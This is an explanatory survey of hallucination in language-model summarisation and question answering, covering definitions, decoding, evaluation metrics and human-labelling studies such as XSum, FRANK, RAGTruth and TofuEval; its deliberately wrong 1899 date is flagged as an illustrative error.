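# Hallucination in summarisation and question answering by language models: classifications, causes and fixes applied during decoding

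## What counts as a hallucination when a source document is given

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, after training on a very large amount of text. People often use one to summarise a document or answer a question from it. They or a search system put the document in the prompt, which is the text the model receives as input. The result usually reads well, but it sometimes contains statements that the document does not support, which researchers call hallucinations.

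Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation systems whose output was fluent but unfaithful to the source sentence. Many people now use it for any false statement by a chatbot, whether or not a document was involved. The older, narrower sense depends on how the output relates to the source document, which is the text the model is supposed to summarise or answer from.

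### Support, paraphrase and inference

The usual definition comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which also introduced the division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. A summary contains a hallucination if it has a span of one or more words that the source document does not support, even if the rest of the sentence is accurate.

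Paraphrasing the source document does not count as hallucination, and neither does stating something a reader can validly infer from it. A summary has to be shorter than its source and usually needs different words, so a rule that accepted only copied wording would exclude most summaries. Valid inference adds no new risk of error, because if everything in the document is true, whatever follows from it is also true. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) express this standard as a logical condition in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*: a document D supports a sentence s if D implies s, whether or not the events and relations in s appear in D in equivalent form.

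The following document is invented, although the Eiffel Tower is real. The last sentence contains a deliberate mistake. Eiffel's company finished the tower in 1889.

> A museum in Leeds will open an exhibition about the Eiffel Tower on 3 March. The exhibition will run for four weeks, and children under 12 will enter free. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower and finished it in 1899.

| Statement in a summary | Class | Reason |
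|---|---|---|
| A Leeds museum is to stage a four-week show about the Eiffel Tower. | Faithful | It restates the first two sentences in other words. |
| A ten-year-old can see the exhibition without paying. | Faithful, by valid inference | Ten is under 12, and children under 12 enter free. |
| The exhibition will run for 12 weeks. | Intrinsic hallucination | The 12 comes from the document, where it is an age. |
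| The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. | Extrinsic hallucination, true | The document does not give the tower's location. |
| The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon. | Extrinsic hallucination, false | The document does not give the tower's location. |

An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source document. In Brunello's example, a passage gives a tower's height as 330 metres (1,083 ft), and the model answers that the tower is 1,083 metres tall. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that a reader could not infer from the document, though some later classifications use "extrinsic" for a conflict with the model's training data.

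Brunello and many others define the intrinsic kind more narrowly, as a direct contradiction of the source. In one article that Ding and colleagues used, golfers hit five holes-in-one in a day, equalling a record from 2002, and Camilo Villegas hit two of them. A summary described Villegas as "tying the record" with his two. The claim uses only information from the article but misrepresents it, so the error is intrinsic under the wider definition. But Ding and colleagues labelled it as fabricated, because the article does not strictly contradict it. Counts of the two kinds are therefore hard to compare across papers that define them differently.

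### Faithful and factual

A statement is faithful if the source document supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. The invented document, which contains a wrong date, provides an example of every combination of the two.

| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower. | Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower in 1899. |
| **Not faithful** | The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. | The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon. |

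*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates factual accuracy from faithfulness to the source because a model can be right about the world but unfaithful to its evidence, or faithful to a misleading source and therefore wrong. If a museum's leaflet gives the wrong date and a model silently corrects it to 1889, the model has contradicted its source, so the correction is an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true. The correction would be useful to someone proofreading the leaflet, but not to someone who needs to know what it says.

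Human labellers also disagree most about what counts as "supported" when a model adds something true. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article says that in 1963 Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and a summary calls him the youngest winner of the Masters Tournament. A labeller who follows golf sees a paraphrase, while others see a new claim that needs checking. The researchers put such sentences in a separate class, for claims that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. Among 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries, about 15% were plainly unfaithful and another 9% fell into this class. The same summaries could therefore have an error rate of 15% or 24%, depending on how strict the labeller is about outside knowledge.

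### The right answer depends on the question

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) opens with an example in which a passage names the previous holder of an office and a user asks who holds it today. If the model copies the name from the passage, the answer is faithful to the passage but out of date. If it gives the newer name, the answer may be factual, but the passage does not support it. If the user instead asks who held the office according to the document, the old name is correct. An evaluator with the same passage therefore has to establish what the user wanted before marking the answer.

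According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, "hallucination" has a settled meaning only once an evaluator specifies a reference (a document, a database, the world at large) and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Their example is a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, followed by the question of where he lives. The reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address is an error if the prompt takes precedence and correct if real-world facts do.

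Their scheme sorts claims into true, false and unknown, and counts only the false ones as hallucinations. With the museum document as the sole reference, the extrinsic addition "The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon" would be unknown, unless the evaluator also stipulates that the document is a complete account. Maynez and colleagues would count it as a hallucination even without that stipulation.

Models do not cleanly separate requests to answer from memory from requests to answer from a passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first recorded answers that a model gave consistently from memory, then paired the questions with passages that agreed or disagreed with those answers. When they instructed GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage and 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. Under the opposite instruction,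 to use only the passage, accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradicting passages than with agreeing ones.

### How a model chooses its words

A model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that at each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The source document affects these scores through attention, the operation that lets the model combine information from earlier positions in the text.

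Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "four", "twelve" and "ten", and the summary so far reads "The exhibition will run for". Let the logits be 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so "four" gets a probability of 7.389 / 11.107, or 0.665.

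| Temperature | "four" | "twelve" | "ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "four". Sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities, so at T = 1 it would write "twelve", the intrinsic error from the earlier table, about one time in four. A common compromise, top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. A total of 0.9 excludes "ten" but keeps "twelve", whose probability is 0.269 after rescaling.

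Greedy decoding is repeatable, but its output may not be faithful to the document. If the logits of "four" and "twelve" were swapped, it would write "twelve" every time. None of these decoding procedures compares the sentence with the document, which affects the choice of token only through the logits. The model then computes the next logits from text that includes the chosen token, even if that token is wrong, and "weeks" follows "twelve" as smoothly as it would follow "four".

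### How researchers score the output

Checking every output by hand is slow, so most studies use automatic measures, and their results are only as good as the measure.

For question answering, the oldest measure is exact match, the share of answers identical to one of the human-written reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). Both can fail to reflect meaning. Against the reference "four weeks", the correct answer "28 days" scores zero on both, while the wrong answer "twelve weeks" gets an F1 of 0.5. In *SQuAD* (2016), the reading-comprehension dataset that made both measures standard, human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "movement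 of the" before "monsoon trough". *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared both measures with human verdicts on 1,288 model answers and found average correlations of 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1.

ROUGE does a similar job for summaries. It counts the words (ROUGE-1) or word pairs (ROUGE-2) that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary, or finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order (ROUGE-L). It doesn't use the source document. If the reference is "The exhibition will run for four weeks", the false summary "The exhibition will run for twelve weeks" shares six of its seven words in order and gets a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.86, while the accurate "The show closes after 28 days" gets 0.15.

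Researchers have also used ROUGE to decide whether short answers are correct, with poor results. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), ROUGE's agreement with human labels on 200 answers was 0.142, against 0.723 for a language model acting as judge. The sample over-represented answers on which the two measures disagreed, so the gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller. Answers of more than 100 tokens also consistently fell below the pass mark, whether or not they were right, and the sampling is less likely to explain this.

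Entailment-based scores do use the source. A model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither takes the document as the premise and the summary's sentences as the claims. This is much closer to the definition of faithfulness, but the scores also respond to other features of the text. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that an entailment-based score reacted strongly to harmless rewording, and that adding sentences with no information to a summary could raise it. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical-trial summaries, the best entailment score had a correlation of only 0.304 with human faithfulness ratings, on a small set of 51 pairs. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, which makes the score a poor way to count extrinsic hallucinations.

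The newest approach is to give a language model the document and the output and ask it to judge the output. These judges usually agree with people more than the older measures do. The best judge Ho and colleagues tried reached an average correlation of 0.85 with human judgments, although the judges had trouble with some kinds of answer, such as job titles. Judges also still miss many unfaithful sentences in summaries. Ding and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught 71% of them and DeepSeek-V3 only 21%.

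A judge may also score a summary using what it learned in training instead of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with GPT-4o-mini and documents altered to contain false claims. The judge rated a true but unsupported summary above the supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate. These errors are rare, but they occur in cases like the museum example, where the document gives the wrong date and a judge that favours 1889 would give the unfaithful summary a higher score.

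## Early human labelling of summaries

The most direct way to measure how often a summariser goes beyond its source is to have people compare each summary with the document and mark the unsupported words. Maynez and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2020, using news summaries from leading systems of the time. Those systems are long obsolete, but their labelled summaries are still used. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, includes 1,250 of them in a yes/no test of whether a model can identify an unfaithful summary.

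### Five summaries of 500 articles

The articles came from XSum, a dataset that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018). They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each of which opens with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's author. They used that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the document to summarise. They wanted a task that no system could solve by copying sentences. About 83% of the word pairs in the reference summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 54% in similar datasets from CNN and the Daily Mail.

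Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set. For each article, they collected the journalist's one-sentence summary and the summaries produced by four systems trained on XSum. PTGen was a recurrent network that could copy words from the article, and TConvS2S was a convolutional network that also received the article's topics. TranS2S and BertS2S were Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. TranS2S started from random weights, while BertS2S started from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of general text.

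Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs, marked the unsupported spans and labelled each span intrinsic or extrinsic. In one article, Zac Goldsmith wins the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and Sadiq Khan appears as his likely Labour rival. TranS2S called Khan a former mayor, an intrinsic hallucination. PTGen named the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", an extrinsic error because the name Nigel does not appear in the article. The journalist's sentence dated the election to 2016, which is true but also extrinsic, because the article does not give the year.

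The table gives percentages of each source's 500 summaries. A summary can contain both kinds of hallucination, and it counts only if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words.

| Source of summary | Either kind | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithful or factual | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 76.9 | 73.1 | 7.4 | not assessed | 23.1 |
| BertS2S | 73.1 | 64.1 | 16.9 | 34.7 | 26.9 |
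| PTGen | 75.3 | 63.3 | 19.9 | 27.3 | 24.7 |
| TConvS2S | 78.5 | 71.5 | 17.7 | 26.9 | 21.5 |
| TranS2S | 79.3 | 68.1 | 19.1 | 25.3 | 20.7 |

These counts are cautious. The four systems' figures add up to about 1,531 summaries, but the researchers sent 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries to a second round of labelling because each contained a marked hallucination. The difference presumably consists of summaries that only one or two annotators had marked. Including those would raise the rate to 93%.

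Counting summaries also does not measure how much of each one is unsupported. PTGen had the fewest summaries with extrinsic material, but its unsupported spans were longer. Annotators marked 12,075 of its words as extrinsic, compared with 9,302 for BertS2S.

### Why the journalists' sentences score so badly

By this measure the journalists did no better than the models, because they had not written their sentences as summaries of the text below them. News writers give background in the introduction and then assume readers know it in the rest of the article. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) points out that the first line may contain background that the article never mentions again, or even the author's name and the publication date, so removing that line removes those facts from the document.

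Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, give a typical case in which an article reports that a fire crew is still at "Plasgran in Manea Road, Wimblington". The introduction describes a fire at a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire, but the rest of the article doesn't say what the factory makes or which county it is in. Dong and colleagues found that 59.9% of the place names in XSum's reference summaries were absent from the articles.

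Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, checked 200 XSum references by hand and found key names or facts missing from the source in 54% of them, compared with 18% in the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. They put references that required non-trivial inference in a separate class, which may partly explain why 54% is lower than the earlier figure of 76.9%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, re-examined the 500 references that Maynez and colleagues had labelled. The extrinsic material included a named entity in 35.9% of them and a number in 18.2%, so at least 19% had only additions of some other kind.

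Most XSum training examples therefore pair a document with a "correct" summary containing something the document does not support, and ordinary training rewards a system for producing similar unsupported details. A model has to guess details, such as the county and the year, that the journalists knew. ROUGE adds to the problem because a summary that guesses "Cambridgeshire" scores higher for matching a word in the reference than one that keeps to the article. When Chen and colleagues replaced unsupported names and numbers in summaries with ones from the article, ROUGE-L on the changed summaries fell from 38.6 to 36.6, although a separate faithfulness score rose.

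The systems may have learned their errors from the references. All four added extrinsic material in fewer summaries than the journalists did, which is consistent with this explanation. A result in *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) is also consistent with it. People judged a BERT-based summariser faithful 95% of the time when it was trained on CNN/Daily Mail and 61% when it was trained on XSum. But the articles and the style of summary also differed between the two datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the references.

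Labels can establish the rates and kinds of error, but not their causes. An annotator sees only the finished text, and a false name could come from the model's memory, a habit learned from the reference summaries or a misreading of the article. Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic errors come from a poor internal representation of the document, and extrinsic ones from generating text as if there were no document. Their data could not test either idea. The study's closest thing to an experiment was its comparison of TranS2S with BertS2S, which differed mainly in pretraining. BertS2S had fewer hallucinations (73.1% against 79.3%), so pretraining seems to have helped slightly.

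### How many additions were true

In the second round, annotators judged whether the 1,869 system summaries were true, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. The researchers left out the journalists' sentences, which they presumed to be accurate. Few of the systems' unfaithful summaries were judged true. Summaries that were unfaithful but true made up 2.6% of the 500 from PTGen, 4.6% of the 500 from TranS2S, 5.4% of the 500 from TConvS2S and 7.8% of the 500 from BertS2S.

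Maynez and colleagues reported that over 90% of BertS2S hallucinations were erroneous. Their full results give about 89%, since 73.1% of the system's summaries contained hallucinations and 7.8% contained hallucinations that were true. About 94% of extrinsic hallucinations across all four systems were erroneous.

Each verdict covered a whole summary, so a summary with one true addition and one false one counted as an error. The result therefore does not mean that nine in ten added details were false. For example, an early GPT model correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016 but invented a politician called "Zac Goldwin", which made its summary false as a whole. The researchers excluded this model from the labelling because of its low ROUGE scores.

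Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, labelled individual entities, such as names, places, dates and numbers. They took 800 summaries of XSum articles by BART, a pretrained model, and checked each of the 2,838 entities against the article and then, if necessary, against the web. If they found nothing online to confirm or refute an entity, they labelled it non-factual.

| Label | Entities | Share |
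|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Extrinsic and true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Extrinsic and false, or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic | 55 | 1.9% |

True additions slightly outnumbered false ones. The claim that more than half of the hallucinated entities were factual holds only if the 55 intrinsic cases are excluded; including them lowers the share to 48%. These figures don't contradict the earlier result, because the summarisation system was better, the labelled units were smaller, and a summary can be false even if every name in it is correct.

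Cao and colleagues also found that true and false additions tended to differ in probability. They estimated each entity's probability twice, once from the summary alone and once with the article added. False additions tended to have low probabilities both times, while true ones often became likely with the article. A simple classifier that used the two probabilities and whether the entity appeared in the article separated factual from non-factual entities with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for checking only whether the entity appeared in the article. Later decoding methods similarly compare predictions with and without the document.

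### Finer classes of error

"Intrinsic" covers errors as different as a swapped name and a misplaced pronoun. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, divided errors into seven categories by which part of the statement is wrong. The examples below apply these categories to the invented museum document.

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
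|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | A museum in Leeds will close an exhibition about the Eiffel Tower on 3 March. |
| Entity | Who or what takes part | Gustave Eiffel's company built the museum. |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower on 3 March. |
| Coreference | A pronoun points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | Eiffel's company finished the tower in 1899. It will run for four weeks. |
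| Discourse link | The order of statements or the causal link between them | Children under 12 will enter free because the exhibition will run for four weeks. |
| Out of article | The information is not in the document | The exhibition will include Eiffel's drawings. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to have a meaning | The exhibition free the tower have opened. |

Crowd workers who had passed a test applied the scheme to 2,250 summaries, with three workers labelling each sentence. They found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones. On CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries are about three sentences long, pretraining reduced some kinds of error more than others. The pretrained model BART had errors in 24% of its summaries, against 75% for an older recurrent system, but coreference errors made up a third of BART's mistakes and only 15% of the older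 system's. XSum summaries have one sentence, so errors between sentences are rare.

Pagnoni and colleagues took the XSum summaries in FRANK from the 2020 study's collection, which covered the same four systems, so comparing the two studies can show how much the labelling scheme matters. The error rates rose to between 84% and 97% in FRANK, partly because two workers out of three were enough to establish an error.

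The mix of errors also changed. In the 2020 labels, extrinsic hallucinations appeared in three to four times as many summaries as intrinsic ones. In FRANK, out-of-article errors made up only 34% to 45% of each system's errors, while predicate, entity and circumstance errors together made up 52% to 58%. One likely reason is that FRANK's entity category covers wrong participants regardless of where the wrong name came from, so "Nigel Goldsmith" could be an entity error in FRANK and an extrinsic hallucination in the earlier study. The finding that early systems erred mostly by adding material therefore depends a good deal on the categories annotators had to use.

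### How far annotators agreed

Agreement between annotators gives some indication of how reliable such counts are. The usual measure, Fleiss's kappa, is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Study | What annotators decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Whether each word was faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic | 0.67 to 0.73 |
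| Maynez and colleagues | Whether a summary was true | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Cao and colleagues | Which of four labels an entity should have | 0.81 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Whether a sentence contained an error | 0.58 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Which category of error it was | 0.39 |

The values are not strictly comparable because the units and annotators differed, but within FRANK, workers clearly found errors easier to notice than to classify. They often disagreed about whether a wrong relation or a wrong detail of time or place distorted the article or came from outside it. They also overlooked pronouns with nothing to refer to, apparently because they had just read the article and filled in the missing name.

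Majority voting removes much of the noise in individual workers' labels. On 201 items, the workers' majority verdict on whether there was an error agreed closely with an expert's (kappa 0.86). FRANK's overall error rates are therefore more reliable than its breakdown by category.

Heavily reworded summaries are harder to judge. In the study by Durmus and colleagues, 70% to 72% of workers agreed with the majority on sentences from XSum, where summaries are heavily reworded, compared with 76% to 95% on CNN/Daily Mail. Workers were answering a yes/no question, so these figures could not fall below 50%.

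### Automatic scores against the labels

Maynez and colleagues used the human labels to check which automatic scores ranked summaries as people did. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they match.

| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore, which matches words by similarity of meaning | 0.190 | 0.116 |
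| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Entailment did best even though its classifier was trained on pairs of sentences rather than whole articles. The question-answering method generated questions from the summary and tried to answer them from the article. It failed partly because a false summary could still yield an easy question. In one summary, an actor with an unsupported name was locked in a caravan. The generated question was who had been locked in, and the answering model found the expected surname in the article.

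The researchers then used entailment to choose the best of the four systems' outputs for each article. Compared with BertS2S alone, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-L from 31.3 to 28.9. They warned that a system could easily score well on entailment alone by copying an article's first sentence, which the article always entails.

The advantage of entailment-based scores over ROUGE was less clear in FRANK. Pagnoni and colleagues controlled for differences between systems and datasets, which can make a score look better than it is. On XSum, two entailment-based scores had a higher rank correlation with human labels than ROUGE did (0.25 and 0.28, against 0.09 to 0.14), but a lower linear correlation (0.07 and 0.04, against 0.15 to 0.17).

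### Should a true addition count as an error?

Maynez and colleagues counted true information added to a summary as hallucination, but considered it "acceptable if they lead to better summaries" that are factual given the document and background knowledge. People also draw on what they know when they summarise for others, and a good sports report depends on it. Cao and colleagues make the same case with an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker". BART's summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which is more helpful to readers who have forgotten who he was.

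Dong and colleagues go further and argue that such additions are part of how journalists write summaries. They also address the concern that added facts can't be traced to a source. Starting from the entities in an article, they followed links in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found about a third of the place names missing from the article one step away. Wimblington, for instance, links to Cambridgeshire. Readers can check these additions against Wikidata, though not against the source document.

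The opposing view is that a summary should contain only what a reader could work out from the source text. Pagnoni and colleagues adopt this rule for FRANK, and later benchmarks for large language models have kept it. *HALoGEN* (2025) and *FaithBench* (2024) count an unfaithful statement as a hallucination even if it is correct.

There are practical reasons to count even true additions as unfaithful. Anyone with the document can check faithfulness, whereas checking truth takes a search, and the answer can change over time. Dong and colleagues ran into this problem when Wikidata listed Joe Biden as the US president, although he had not yet taken office when the XSum articles were published. Readers also can't tell a true addition from a false one by looking at it, and among the unfaithful summaries from BertS2S, about eight failed the truth check for every one that passed.

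Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* that automatic judges also had this difficulty. They inserted true or false descriptions into accurate summaries, for example calling Belfast a city of the United Kingdom or a city in America, and asked language models to sort the results into faithful, unfaithful but true, and false. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, reached an average F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Looking up evidence raised its score only to 0.50. True additions were the main obstacle, and the judges' background knowledge biased their verdicts.

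The case for tolerating additions is therefore strongest when they are usually true and the reader wants to understand an event, and weakest when the reader needs to know what a particular document contains. Cao and colleagues counted true additions separately, which serves both kinds of reader. BART's rate of extrinsic entities is 30% if true additions are counted with false ones, and 15% if the true ones are accepted.

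## Human labelling of large language models and the revised classifications

Each system in the early labelling studies performed one task, so every output could be checked against a source document. A large language model performs whatever task its prompt specifies. It may summarise a report and then answer a question from memory, and only the summary has a source document. The division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations does not cover answers from memory, so researchers have revised it in conflicting ways.

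### Factuality and faithfulness errors

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) sorts errors by what the output conflicts with. A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts or makes a claim that nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction or documents, or contradicts another part of the same output. The examples in the table come from the survey.

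| Class | Sub-kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contradiction | A model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. |
| Factuality | Fabrication | A model blames the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | A user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that it is Paris. |
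| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | A passage says the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary says it rises in mountain ranges. |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | A model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. |

Only context inconsistency concerns the source document, and it seems to cover both of the older kinds of error, intrinsic and extrinsic. The Nile summary is an intrinsic error because it misstates something in the passage. In another of the survey's examples, a model summarises a story about a Dr Kim and adds that Kim is from South Korea, which would be an extrinsic error. A count of context inconsistencies therefore does not distinguish misstatements of the document from additions to it.

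The two main classes also overlap. If a summary of the museum document puts the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, the claim is both unsupported and false, and an annotator who can give only one label has to decide which fault matters more.

The split is still in use, for instance in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), but some later schemes have added to it. *HAD* (2025) lists 11 kinds of hallucination, including omission, in which the output leaves out details when the task calls for a complete account. Omission does not count as hallucination under the definition by Maynez and colleagues.

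### Two meanings of "extrinsic"

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) objects that the survey by Huang and colleagues confuses hallucination with factual error. *HalluLens* defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's prompt or training data. By this definition, a model that repeats a mistake from its training data makes a factual error but does not hallucinate.

One revised classification keeps the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines both. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or lacks support in it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the prompt neither supports nor refutes it. The table applies the three schemes to the museum example.

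| Output | Maynez and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of the document adds that the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. | Extrinsic | Context inconsistency | Intrinsic |
| A summary of the document adds that the Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon. | Extrinsic | Context inconsistency and factual contradiction | Intrinsic and extrinsic |
| Without any document, a model says that Eiffel's company finished the tower in 1899. | Not covered | Factual contradiction | Extrinsic, unless the training data gave 1899 |

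The sentence about Paris is extrinsic in the oldest scheme and intrinsic in the newest.

The main argument for the newer definition is that hallucination and ignorance need different remedies. Having a model decline to answer when it is unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while a search system can supply facts that the model never learned. However, the definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore generated questions from Wikipedia, which they assumed most advanced models had trained on. In practice, they checked answers against Wikipedia, much as a test of factual accuracy would.

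Comparing "extrinsic" rates across the schemes can lead to false conclusions because the rates can measure different things. Cao and colleagues found that 30% of the entities in BART's summaries were extrinsic. GPT-4o's rate on the short Wikipedia questions in HalluLens was 45%, but this is the share of its attempted answers that were wrong, and it had no document to summarise. The two figures therefore don't show that newer models add more unsupported material to summaries.

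The same confusion can affect claims about fixes. A decoding method that keeps a model's output consistent with its source document should reduce extrinsic hallucinations in the older sense, but it cannot be applied when the prompt contains no document. Research on summarisation generally still uses "extrinsic" in the older sense.

### RAGTruth: responses to retrieved passages

The largest of the main human-labelled collections, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant material and puts it in the prompt. It contains 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 inputs. Some inputs were everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, and others were news articles to summarise. The rest were database records and customer reviews of restaurants and nightlife venues, from which the model had to describe the business.

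Two annotators independently marked the unsupported spans in each response, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Annotators found hallucinations in 43% of responses, so two people flagging responses at random at that rate would have agreed about 51% of the time. Agreement on responses therefore gives a kappa of roughly 0.83, well above the 0.58 that crowd workers reached in FRANK when deciding whether a sentence contained an error.

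Annotators labelled each span as a conflict with the source or as baseless information, and as evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, the source passage gave 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the model gave 20 to 32 weeks. Subtle baseless information includes inferred details and sentiments that the source does not express. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. Additions had also outnumbered distortions in the 2020 labels. True additions counted as hallucinations, but annotators flagged them so that other researchers could exclude them.

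The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one hallucination, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Question answering | Summaries | Business descriptions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.6 | 5.7 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 28.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4 | 22.5 | 83.5 | 47.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3 | 31.3 | 95.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6 | 46.0 | 86.0 | 61.8 |
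| Mistral 7B | 38.2 | 65.4 | 92.7 | 65.9 |

The high rates for business descriptions are partly due to a labelling rule. Models often treated an empty database field as "no", for example by stating that a restaurant had no outdoor seating when the database had no entry for it. Annotators counted this as baseless information. Other frequent errors involved opening times and business attributes.

Summaries of the longest third of articles averaged 0.44 hallucinated spans, compared with 0.29 for the shortest third. In both summaries and answers to questions, hallucinations clustered towards the end of the response.

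All six models date from 2023 and are obsolete. Researchers still use the labels to test programs that detect hallucinations, as in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

### TofuEval: summaries of conversations

News articles are fairly easy to summarise because a journalist has already put the facts in order. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) instead used 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, each 800 to 1,200 words long. Five models summarised each one three times, focusing on a different topic each time. Professional linguistic annotators checked the resulting 1,479 summaries sentence by sentence and wrote an explanation for every error.

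About a quarter of the topics were marginal, meaning the speakers barely discussed them, and summaries of these topics contained more errors. The figures below are percentages of summaries with at least one unfaithful sentence.

| | Interviews, main topics | Interviews, marginal topics | Meetings, main topics | Meetings, marginal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.2 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 19.8 |
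| Average of all five models | 37.2 | 46.0 | 30.4 | 43.6 |

When asked to summarise a marginal topic, most of the models added information from outside the conversation, which Tang and colleagues attributed to reliance on model memory. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this much less. It often wrote about something else instead, and occasionally replied that the speakers had not discussed the topic. Asking for a summary of something the document hardly covers can therefore provoke extrinsic hallucinations.

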